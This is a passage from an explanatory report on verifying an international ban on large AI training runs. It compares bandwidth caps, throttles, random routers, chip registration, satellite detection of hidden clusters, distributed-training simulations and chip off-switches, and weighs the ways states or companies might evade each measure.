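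Much of the spread comes from different assumptions about normal inference. The lowest cap is based on the average text traffic of a whole company. Lucid assumes a rack running at full capacity, reading about 75 times as many tokens a second as that average. It also allows nearly four times as many bytes per token, then up to ten times more for images, and at least doubles the result as a safety margin.

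Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 1 MB/s limit suits the small servers they used. They estimate 1.4 MB/s for a 72-chip pod, which exceeds that limit, so the cap would have to rise with the number of chips. If it rose in proportion, 72 chips would get 36 MB/s, and Lucid's figure would be about 3.5 times the cap instead of 125 times.

### The estimate from Google's traffic

The proposed 100 KB/s cap is based on an estimate that contains an error. The essay's estimate uses figures of 480 trillion tokens a month for Google's traffic and about 3 million H100-equivalents for its computing capacity. That is about 185 million tokens a second for the whole company, or 6,000 a second for a rack of 100 H100-equivalents. At a little over three bytes per token, each rack would receive 20 KB/s, which matches the essay's result. The error is in the essay's stated rate of 12 billion tokens a second per rack, which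 is far more than all of Google was processing. It does not affect the proposed cap, which is five times the 20 KB/s.

A bigger problem is that the token and chip counts come from different periods. Google was processing 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025, according to *I/O 2026*, a speech by its chief executive (Pichai, 2026). The essay's chip count is from late 2025, when the traffic had reached 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, as reported in The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*. Using figures from the same period gives an average of about 54 KB/s per rack.

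Google's traffic has since risen to more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to a figure Pichai gave in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents. On these figures, each rack would handle an average of about 25,000 tokens, or 80 KB, per second, so a cap that once allowed five times the average traffic would now barely cover it.

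A busy rack would need more than the average. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that Google divides its computing capacity among training, its own products and cloud customers, in proportions that outsiders don't know. If a third of the chips handled all of these tokens, each of their racks would need 240 KB/s. But some of the tokens, such as the reasoning a model writes for itself before it answers, may never leave a pod. The Decoder argues that Google's total mostly reflects computing effort rather than actual use.

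### Choosing the level

Scher and Thiergart set their bandwidth cap by estimating what both inference and training need. Inference on their pod needed 85 KB/s. For training, they assumed a developer who exchanges gradients a hundred times less often and compresses them a hundredfold, which cuts the traffic from 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s. They set the cap at roughly a hundredth of that, 125 KB/s, so that such a run would take about a hundred times longer than normal. A run of 10^24 FLOP that normally takes 23 days on a thousand H100s would then take more than six years. They describe the ten-thousandfold reduction in traffic as a rough guess, partly because the compression result comes from adjusting existing models and not from pre-training.

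The margin was thin even then, and newer hardware may have eliminated it. By Lucid's figures, a 72-chip rack trains more than five times as fast as the 128 H100s in the Llama run, so the same low-communication training would need about 73 MB/s. A cap at a hundredth of that rate would allow 0.73 MB/s, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that text inference on such a rack needs 1.4 MB/s, and more with normal formatting and encryption. A verifier would have to accept either a smaller slowdown in training or slower inference.

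Setting separate limits on incoming and outgoing data would recover some of the margin. Text services receive more data than they send. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a pod needed 85 KB/s for incoming text but only 17 KB/s for answers. Training has to send gradients both ways, so a tighter limit on outgoing data would slow it without affecting text services, though this limit wouldn't suit pods that generate images.

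The effect of a traffic limit also depends on the period over which the verifier measures traffic. Lucid would average it over 60 seconds, which allows bursts of up to 7.5 GB. Sarbakysh and Moskvin combine their limit with an alarm at 2 GB an hour, an average of 0.56 MB/s.

Loading a model requires an exception to most of these caps. At 125 KB/s, Llama would take about 75 days to load, so Scher and Thiergart would occasionally allow full speed, for example once every 48 hours. The copies could exchange gradients then too, but they would have taken about 28,000 steps since the last exchange, whereas published low-communication methods typically take 100 to 500 steps between exchanges.

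Lucid's cap of 125 MB/s would let a 6 TB model load in about 13 hours. It would also allow the low-communication training run that Scher and Thiergart want to stop, since that run needs 73 MB/s and a rack has enough memory to train a model of Llama's size. Lucid aims its design at models too large for any single pod, about ten times the size of today's biggest. Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much computation as the MIRI draft would allow, so a government enforcing that ban would need a much lower cap or some other check on what the pods were doing.

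## Ways to cap the links between chips

Once an agreement sets a bandwidth cap, someone has to install something to enforce it on each pod. The options range from pulling out cables to designing chips that can exchange data only with chosen chips. The crude methods could start almost at once, but a technician could undo them just as fast. Limits built into the chips would be harder to undo but would take years to put in place. All of these methods require a decision about how many chips belong in a pod.

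### Choosing the size of a pod

A pod has to be large enough to run a model efficiently but too small to train a forbidden one in a useful time. Memory determines the minimum pod size for inference. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 GB at two bytes per parameter, and a server with eight H100s has 640 GB, so an operator would need two servers, or 16 chips. Larger pods run the same model more efficiently because each chip has more memory left for serving many users at once.

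Scher and Thiergart guess that these gains continue up to about 128 chips. They chose 128 for their example because Meta spread each copy of Llama over 128 H100s for most of its pre-training, so the figure reflects efficient training rather than inference. They had inference speeds only for 16 chips and scaled them up to 128. They call this a major source of error, since companies publish little about their large inference clusters.

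Training needs much more memory than inference because the chips have to hold a gradient and some running totals for every parameter, as well as the parameters themselves. Lucid Computing allows 8 bytes per parameter for a memory-saving training method and about 16 for a conventional one. On those figures, 128 H100s could train a model of up to 1.3 trillion parameters with the memory-saving method or 640 billion with the conventional one, both larger than Llama. Sixteen H100s could still run Llama, but the largest model they could train would have only 80 to 160 billion parameters. At half their peak speed, they would also need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, compared with six months for 128.

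Smaller pods therefore enforce a ban better, but operators lose the efficiency of large racks. Nvidia has largely fixed the pod size for its current racks by joining each rack's 72 chips into one unit with copper links. Lucid uses such a rack as its pod. The rack has 13.5 TB of fast memory. Lucid estimates that Anthropic's Claude Fable has 6 trillion parameters, which would take up 6 TB at one byte each and leave the rest for users' conversations and intermediate results. As models grow, operators will ask for larger pods, which can also train larger models.

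### Removing the fast cables

The crudest method is to unplug the InfiniBand cables between racks, remove their switches and leave only slow connections. An inspector can check this by looking, without trusting a device or reading code.

The remaining connections have to be very slow, though. Data centres also have ordinary Ethernet networks, which can be fast enough for training. The two servers in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's trial were connected by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link, without InfiniBand, and their training runs averaged 2 to 3 GB/s over it. Such a link can carry 12.5 GB/s, so DeepSeek-R1's gradient would cross it in under two minutes. If each training step would otherwise take ten seconds, training would run about 11 times slower, which a government with plenty of chips might accept.

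A basic one-gigabit cable carries 125 MB/s, which matches Lucid's proposed cap but is a thousand times the limit in Scher and Thiergart's example. They expect an effective cap would have to be lower than the speed of standard Ethernet cables.

Inspectors would also have to find every network in the building, because removing one achieves little if another still connects the same racks. There is no standard network layout, according to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya's 2026 study of devices that monitor data-centre traffic. Some data centres have separate networks for computing, storage and outside traffic, while others combine them.

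Unplugging the cables between racks requires almost no new equipment, but the operator loses every service that depends on several racks working together. The main weakness is that anyone with access can plug the cables back in. Scher and Thiergart see some benefit in this, because governments could easily lift the limits if large training runs became safe, and might sign more readily knowing they could leave. But a new government could drop the restriction as soon as it took office, and they cite the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent. They think unplugging cables would work but may not be a good long-term solution.

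### Software that reports traffic

A verifier could instead leave the cables in place and have the operator report how much data crosses them. In the version Sarbakysh and Moskvin built, the operator installs a small program supplied by the verifier on every server. The program reads the server's network counters and sends the figures to a database, and an alarm goes off if traffic exceeds the agreed limits.

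The monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, so an operator could send a short burst between readings without setting off the alarm for high speed. A second alarm, for total traffic above 2 GB an hour, limits how much data an operator could send this way undetected. Sending one DeepSeek-R1 gradient without triggering the second alarm would take 28 days. The monitor covered only the main Ethernet connection and the links inside each server, so it would have missed traffic over a second network card or the management network.

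The bigger problem is that the program runs on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable" and think an average developer could conceal violations. A security chip in each server could sign a record of the software running there, which would make reports harder to fake, but the verifier would still need to know that the program was watching every link. The software would be almost useless against a government that wanted to cheat. Sarbakysh and Moskvin see it as a way to build confidence within one country, where companies could adopt it voluntarily and a regulator could add outside checks later.

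### Throttling devices

A throttle is a device on the cables leaving a pod that limits how fast data can pass. If it is separate from the servers, the operator can't defeat it by changing the servers' software. Scher and Thiergart propose a throttle with a physical switch that sets the limit to either 1 megabit a second (125 KB/s) for normal use or 400 gigabits a second (50 GB/s) for exceptions. An inspector or a camera can see the switch's position. The traffic can stay encrypted because the throttle only has to count the data.

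The engineering firm Amodo built a prototype throttle in 2026, around the time Sarbakysh and Moskvin were testing their software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo limited the traffic of individual trays (shelves of a rack that each hold a few chips) using data processing units (DPUs), network cards with their own processors. They take Amodo's success as further evidence that bandwidth caps are workable.

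Although a tray is much smaller than a pod, throttling each tray's network cables in a 72-chip Nvidia rack would not limit the copper links between trays. The rack could still work as one pod, with a cap equal to the sum of its trays' limits. Engineers can program DPUs, which makes them convenient for a prototype but a weaker safeguard than a mechanical switch. Anyone who can load new software onto a DPU can raise the cap, and inspectors have to open the operator's server to examine a DPU inside it.

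The cost depends on where the devices go. Cankaya estimated the cost of network taps, which copy traffic so that a verifier can check it later. Taps on the few fibres that leave a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the facility's price, and taps on the connections inside the building would cost roughly 0.2–1.5%. Few throttles would be needed on the outgoing fibres, but they would not stop the pods inside from training together. Throttles on the internal connections should be cheaper than taps there, because they don't have to copy and record hundreds of gigabits a second.

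The copper links inside a rack are harder to tap. A manufacturer would have to modify the rack's switch chips or insert devices that read and regenerate each signal. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin. This is another reason to draw a pod's boundary at the edge of the rack.

A throttle only works if the pod has no other way to communicate. Scher and Thiergart worry about hidden radio transmitters. A transmitter running at 500 megabits a second, about the speed of a 5G phone, would carry 500 times as much data as their cap allows. They suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

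Messages hidden inside permitted traffic are a serious problem for network taps but matter less for a throttle. With taps, the verifier has to account for what the traffic contains, and an operator can hide data in the addressing information or in the exact timing of transmissions. A throttle counts the addressing information like any other data, and variations in timing could add only a little more.

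### Two states, two devices

In an agreement between the United States and China, neither government would trust a throttle built by the other. In a Chinese data centre, American inspectors would suspect that a Chinese device let extra data through, while the Chinese operator would suspect that an American device could be used to spy or to shut the facility down by some hidden means.

Lucid suggests installing one throttle from each government, one after the other on the same cable. All data has to pass through both, so the slower one sets the speed. If the Chinese throttle secretly allowed 1 GB/s, the American one would still hold the traffic to the agreed cap. Each government only has to trust its own throttle to enforce the limit. American data centres would have the same pair.

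The operator needs separate precautions against spying. It can encrypt the traffic before it reaches the foreign device. It can also put its own device between the foreign one and the outside world, and check that the data coming out matches the data that went in. Cankaya proposes a similar arrangement for taps, in which splitters in the optical fibre give the operator a copy of every bit that the verifier's device sends out. Keeping the devices simple also helps, because experts from both sides can take samples apart to see what they do.

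A second device makes the connection less reliable, however. If either device breaks, or its owner finds a way to turn it off, the pod loses contact with its users. An agreement would need rules about who may replace a failed device and how quickly, since an operator could fake a breakdown to get a throttle removed. Two devices also wouldn't stop a cable from bypassing both, so inspectors would still need seals and cameras.

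### Loading a model through the cap

A very low cap makes loading a model impractical, so Scher and Thiergart's throttle has a fast setting. At 50 GB/s, Llama would load in about 16 seconds, and the switch could return to the slow setting within a minute. Someone would have to supervise the switching for every pod. A large data centre might have hundreds of pods, so the verifier would probably want an automatic timer, which both sides would also have to trust.

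The fast setting would also let pods exchange gradients, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading a model only requires incoming data, while pods that train together must also send results out. A switch that lifted the cap only for incoming data would keep outgoing traffic limited.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest loading models through a server that the verifier trusts. The operator would copy the model to this server, which would confirm that the model was permitted and then send it to the pod at full speed.

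A simple way to do this would be to use a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number computed from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. If a pod reloads a file with the same fingerprint as before, the transfer can't contain new training results. The server could compute the fingerprint from an encrypted file, so that the verifier would never see the parameters.

A fingerprint doesn't show where a new model came from, though, and companies update their models often. The verifier would have to trace the origin of each new version or examine its parameters, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart think the United States and China might need to collaborate for years to build computers that both would trust with such secrets.

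Operators could avoid some loading by storing the model inside the pod. Lucid's example pod has 4 TB of fast storage, which is too little for its 6 TB model. More storage would also help a cheater, because it could hold training data that does not fit in memory. Lucid therefore recommends limiting each pod's storage, having operators declare the amount, and checking it with physical inspections.

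### Lucid Computing's random router

Lucid Computing's design combines a throttle on each pod with a router that controls where incoming data goes. When the company published the design, it had not yet built the system or let anyone try to defeat it, but it planned to do both at a partner's cluster in the following months. Lucid sells verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the method.

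The router sends each request to a random pod in a group of at least 100. Lucid wants this to block pipeline parallelism, in which each pod has to reach the pod that holds the model's next layers. If only one pod in a group of 100 holds those layers, about one message in 100 reaches it.

A cheater could improve the odds by putting the same layers on several pods, but the pods have limited memory. Training a model with 60 trillion parameters would take 480 TB by Lucid's lower estimate, about 36 times the fast memory of one rack, so any given layer could be on at most one pod in 36. The cheater would have to send each message 36 times on average, or 16 times if the rack's slower memory could also hold training data. Each misdirected message would use up part of the receiving pod's cap.

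Lucid estimates that the cap and the router together would make such a run at least 350 times slower, and probably 1,000 to 10,000 times slower. Anthropic's Claude generated the analysis behind these figures. Its assumptions are generous to the cheater, such as perfect scheduling and no breakdowns, but the figures come from calculation rather than a test.

The analysis also warns that an operator who can choose which pods belong to which router could defeat the router by filling a group with pods that hold the same layers. Every pod in the group could then use any message that arrived, and the slowdown would fall to 90 to 220 times, or as little as 25 times if the cheater also compressed the data. Lucid recommends that auditors oversee a random assignment of pods to routers and repeat it regularly. After each reshuffle, a cheater would need 30 to 70 hours per pod to move the training data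 back into place.

Rival states would also have to agree on a source of random choices. Each side could commit to a secret random number before seeing the other's, and the two sides could then combine the numbers to pick the pod. The choice would be unpredictable as long as at least one side was honest. Putting two devices in series, which works for throttles, would not work for routers, because the second router alone would pick the pod.

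The most burdensome requirement for AI companies is that a pod could only receive requests and return answers, with all tools running outside it. Lucid expects that ordinary text services would need only modest changes. But engineers could no longer fix problems interactively inside a pod, install software when needed or connect it directly to a database. Companies would also lose the benefit of caching because requests would be routed randomly.

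Lucid suggests letting an overloaded pod stop taking new requests for about ten seconds. The number of pods doing this at once would need a limit. Otherwise a cheater could steer a message to a chosen pod by withdrawing all the others.

The router would add little to a ban at 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with that much compute fits in a single rack, so every pod could hold a complete copy and use the same combined adjustments. The order in which pods received messages would hardly matter, so only the cap would slow the exchange. Lucid does not count training within one pod as part of the threat.

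### Chips that link only within a fixed set

The most permanent option is for the manufacturer to build the limit into the chips, so that no one can easily link one small group of chips to another. Kulp and colleagues proposed a design of this kind, called Fixed Set, for RAND.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the links between chips, which could be used to enforce a cap on those links. Each chip could hold a secret key and exchange data at full speed only with chips that proved they held a matching one. If a technician plugged in a cable from another group of chips, the chips at either end could not read each other's data. The same encryption would help protect a company's models from theft.

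With a lock built into the chip, governments would need fewer inspectors in data centres but would rely on the manufacturer and on the chip's resistance to tampering. That is a lot of trust for rival governments to place in one company. China would have to believe that a lock in an American chip had no other purpose, and the United States would have to believe that Chinese chipmakers were installing an equivalent lock.

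The lock would also have to withstand a government with its own laboratories, because an attacker who extracted the keys could link any number of chips. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against state-level attackers among the open problems, along with privacy, cost and the variety of ways companies connect their chips. Replacing failed chips would also be awkward, because whoever had the power to admit a replacement to a set could use that power to enlarge the set.

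A fixed set of chips would reduce the breakout problem, because a government that left the agreement could not restore its clusters by reconnecting cables. But operators could not easily enlarge the set if new models needed more chips, and the millions of chips already in use would not have this restriction.

Scher and Thiergart describe a compromise for existing hardware. Technicians would attach a secure processor to each chip to control which other chips it could exchange data with, and seal both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it.

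*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Burga, a fellow at the American think tank Institute for Progress, proposed using export rules to encourage manufacturers to develop such features. Under the proposal, a company in a less trusted country could import only 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, but up to 1,700 if the chips had approved security features, such as fixed sets or bandwidth limits. This would have amended an exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States has since repealed. Burga also warned against relying on these features in chips sold to China or Russia, since a determined state might get around them, but a training ban would have to rely on them against such states.

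### Readiness and cost

The hardware time estimates below are Scher and Thiergart's from 2024, and the software estimates are Sarbakysh and Moskvin's. The estimate for new chips includes the time to replace much of the existing stock.

| Method | Time needed | Main cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Removing fast cables | Could start as soon as inspectors have access | Loss of work shared between racks |
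| Reporting software | About two weeks of work for one engineer | Very little |
| Throttles on pods | Less than two years | Equipment, and slower service if the cap is too low |
| Throttles with a random router | No tested version yet, though the parts are standard | Redesigned services and lost caching |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | One to three years | Equipment, installation and sealed servers |
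| New chips with built-in limits | Two to five years | Replacement of existing chips |

The equipment would be a small part of the total cost. Rodriguez and Cox report that the hardware for all the checks in *Plan A* might add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre, or $10–100 million for one that costs $10 billion. A cap that halved that data centre's output would cost its owner far more.

None of the more sophisticated options is ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow operators to turn the data centres back on. Removing the fast cables might avoid a complete shutdown, since any rack that can hold a whole model could still serve users.

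A government that needed to act quickly could therefore start with the cables and add throttles as manufacturers produced them. Work on locks inside chips would have to start earlier. Scher and Thiergart include secure processors among the tools that developers should begin work on well before an agreement, because design and manufacturing would take years even with strong political will.

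## Limits on who may hold AI chips, and how many together

A bandwidth cap slows only the chips that inspectors know about. Ten thousand H100s in an undeclared building, with ordinary fast cables between them, could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about three days at 40% of their peak speed. Proposals for a training ban therefore also require owners to register their chips and keep any sizeable group in a monitored facility.

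Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a country could track most of its chips and still miss enough for a large training run. The danger depends much more on the number of hidden chips than on their share of the world's total.

### The 16-chip limit

Under the MIRI draft, owners may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, have links between them faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on the same job over any network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A single modern rack exceeds the limit several times over.

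Scher and colleagues chose this number to fit the draft's limits on training. At an average of 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second. They would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach 10^24, where the prohibition begins.

The draft gives shorter times, 7.3 days and two years. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and the faster 8-bit arithmetic. They call a forbidden run on 16 chips "somewhat impractical". This is a modest claim, because someone breaking the ban might well wait two years.

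A lower limit would slow such a cheat further, but authorities would have to find smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They would still consider lowering the limit to 8 chips if 16 proved too lax.

### Registering and moving the chips

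Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit and bring it into a monitored facility. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections, and the country would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, so nobody could write off a chip and later repair it.

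Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are and install monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips into larger facilities. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find the largest clusters first:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Under monitoring by | Especially useful methods |
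|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | Owners' reports, satellite images |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, payments to owners |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | Payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |

The last row extends well past the 120-day deadline. Owners of small clusters would have to report them by then, but authorities might need two years to track down those who didn't.

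Investigators would start the search by comparing sales records from chipmakers, server manufacturers and distributors with the register. Even a secret government project probably bought its chips from a traceable seller at some point. Investigators would also look at electricity use. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city and needs transmission lines that are visible in satellite images. Inspectors might also visit every aluminium smelter, because a smelter could be converted into a data centre without a noticeable change in its power use.

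For smaller clusters, investigators would rely more on people who help build and run data centres, such as electricians, cooling engineers and hardware sellers. Investigators could interview them or reward them for reporting hidden chips. Governments could also buy chips from owners who did not want to move them, and police could pose as dealers to catch illegal buyers.

Most of these methods work better for a government searching its own territory than for one checking on a rival. Barnett warns that states may refuse to include chips in military data centres, and that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips. The draft would allow sensitive sites to rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access. That might persuade armies to accept it, but each side would have the weakest evidence about the sites it suspects most.

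New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to its installation, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The executive council could also limit annual production to stop any country from building up a large reserve before leaving the agreement.

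Taiwan's disputed status complicates this plan, but Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China is also developing its own supply chain, which inspectors would have to monitor separately.

### How many chips could stay hidden

The main proposals assume that a large number of chips will be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, though they doubt that any government yet has a large secret AI data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar figure from production data. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace much of the rest, leaving about a million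 unaccounted for.

If 99% of AI chips are in large data centres, as Kokotajlo estimates for *Plan A*, about 200,000 of the chips in Epoch AI's count are outside them. Many may belong to small companies and universities with nothing to hide. But even 100,000 H100s in one place could perform 10^24 FLOP in seven hours at 40% utilisation.

Bringing so many chips together would make them easier to detect, so the size of the largest site that could escape notice matters as much as the total. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, stopping new chips from escaping, and finding those already hidden. They expect the third to fail first if the ban had to cover much smaller clusters. They argue that the first two would still be possible, since in the worst case governments could switch off the declared data centres or halt chip production.

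They put the breaking point at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use around 10 megawatts. A site of that size usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. Another researcher trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, it found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all those below. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container.

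These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be hard to hide. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Detection at that scale is far too coarse to enforce the MIRI ban. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B and about 60 times the draft's limit of 10^24. In the same time, 160 H100s could reach that limit. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit only runs above 10^27 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s eight years. Satellites could do much more to enforce this higher limit, but it would allow runs 26 times the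 size of Llama's. To enforce the MIRI limit, governments would depend mainly on sales records and informants.

Better training methods would make this harder. The MIRI draft assumes that the computation needed for training falls threefold each year, which is the lowest of the estimates Barnett cites. Those estimates go as high as sixtyfold.

### Training across many small sites

A cheat could also spread chips across many small sites, each within the 16-chip limit, and use low-communication training to train one model over the internet. The draft forbids this because it counts chips working on the same job as one group. But an inspector who found one site might struggle to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

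Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator to estimate how much training such a network could do. Rahman works at MIRI and was testing a weakness in MIRI's own proposal. In the main scenarios, each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents and a 100 Mbps (12.5 MB/s) internet connection, and the run lasts about two years.

The simulator starts with the number of operations the chips could perform and subtracts the losses from training across separate sites. Copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and compression makes the adjustments they share less accurate. The largest loss is usually the work wasted when results from many copies are combined. A separate correction accounts for memory, because a small site can hold only a small model, and training a small model for a very long time uses computation inefficiently.

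The table gives the cheapest arrangement Rahman found for each amount of training. The last column shows how much computation a single ordinary cluster would need to train an equally good model of a more suitable size.

| Training achieved (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24, the MIRI limit | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3.3 × 10^24, as for DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |
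| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Two sites with a total of 32 chips could break the ban. This is plausible even without the simulator, since by Scher and colleagues' own figures a single site could reach the limit in two years. Larger runs quickly become inefficient. The run in the last row costs about 2,400 times as much as the one in the first, but its model is only as good as one from an efficient run 16 times the size. Small sites are therefore much better suited to breaking a low limit than to catching up with the leading AI companies.

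The estimates for the largest networks are the least certain. Rahman based the main efficiency formulas on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, then extended them to up to 250 times more copies. The largest real run of this kind that Rahman cites used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the MIRI limit. The simulator also assumes that the cheat has enough training data and that no site is slow or breaks down. Rahman still considers the main finding, that networks of small sites could exceed existing and proposed limits, to be robust.

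Slowing connections to 10 megabits a second (1.25 MB/s) would raise the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion. That speed is close to the cap Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed for servers in declared data centres. A government could impose such a limit there, but hidden sites would use ordinary broadband, and Rahman rejects slowing everyone's internet connection as an extreme measure.

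### The memory limit

The original 16-chip limit counted only computing speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay within the limit while holding more than three times as much memory as 16 H100s. It could then train a larger model, which avoids some of the losses in Rahman's simulation.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced that the draft now also requires any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to be registered and monitored. Rahman estimates that this reduces the largest model an unregistered site could train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A cheat would need about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model. Rahman also estimates that a 10^25 FLOP run would cost roughly 50% more, while MIRI said in its earlier announcement that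 the cost would nearly double.

The change does not prevent the cheapest violation, because two sites with 16 H100s each comply with both limits. It is more useful against large networks, where every extra site requires more purchases and more technicians who might report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays fraud whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties. In 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling.

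Rahman rates such rewards as highly effective against companies and other private groups but not against states, which can keep their employees beyond the reach of foreign investigators. No measure gets a high rating against states, but a chip register with location checks, the memory limit and short-notice inspections each get a medium one.

### Chips that reveal their location

Governments could also use the chips themselves to find hidden sites. In one method, a server in a known place sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so someone trying to cheat can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

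Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers a software version feasible in the near term and cites an estimate that setting up the servers and running them for several years would cost under $1 million. But a chip that is never online cannot reply, so the authorities would know it was missing without knowing where to look.

The US Congress is considering a more limited measure, the Chip Security Act, to detect the smuggling of exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March would let officials choose periodic audits instead of location signals. The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could meet them, according to an MIT Technology Review report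 relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

### Licences that expire and built-in off-switches

A government cannot send a shutdown command to a chip it cannot find. An expiring licence avoids this problem because the chip stops working, or slows down, unless its owner regularly renews the licence. In a version Kulp and colleagues described for RAND, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance.

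The H100 already has some of the parts needed for licensing: it holds keys installed at manufacture, checks that its firmware (built-in software) carries a valid signature, and counts the operations it performs. A firmware update might add licensing to chips already in use. But owners could refuse the update, and Ansari notes that the counters were designed for debugging, not to resist tampering. An attacker with physical access might also need to defeat only one security mechanism.

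Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each future chip. Each circuit controls some essential function, such as adding numbers or directing data, and works as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, the circuit has no allowance and blocks its function.
2. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority.
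3. The authority signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed number of operations to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the circuit blocks its function again when none is left.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. The chip can check signatures but not create them, so an attacker who took it apart would not find the secret key. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

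An attacker could still try to alter the circuits with a focused beam of ions or disrupt their checks with voltage changes or a laser. Petrie's defence is to repeat the circuits on each chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them on every chip without damaging the functions they control. The design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Petrie treats an open attack by a government as a harder case, partly because the government might have helped design or manufacture the chips. Stealing the authority's key would be easier than altering thousands of chips, so Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each licence.

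No one has built such a chip. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. Until then, someone with a hidden stock of older chips could keep using them without a licence.

Off-switches could also shorten the time a government had to train a forbidden model after leaving an agreement, because its licences might run out within days. Many governments would reject them because other countries could then shut down their AI services. Heise's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that China's internet regulator has accused Nvidia of putting kill switches and tracking features in its chips. Nvidia denied this in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* and said its chips should not have them. A treaty that relied on off-switches would need governments to accept them and Nvidia to build them.

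## Tests of whether a cap stops pre-training

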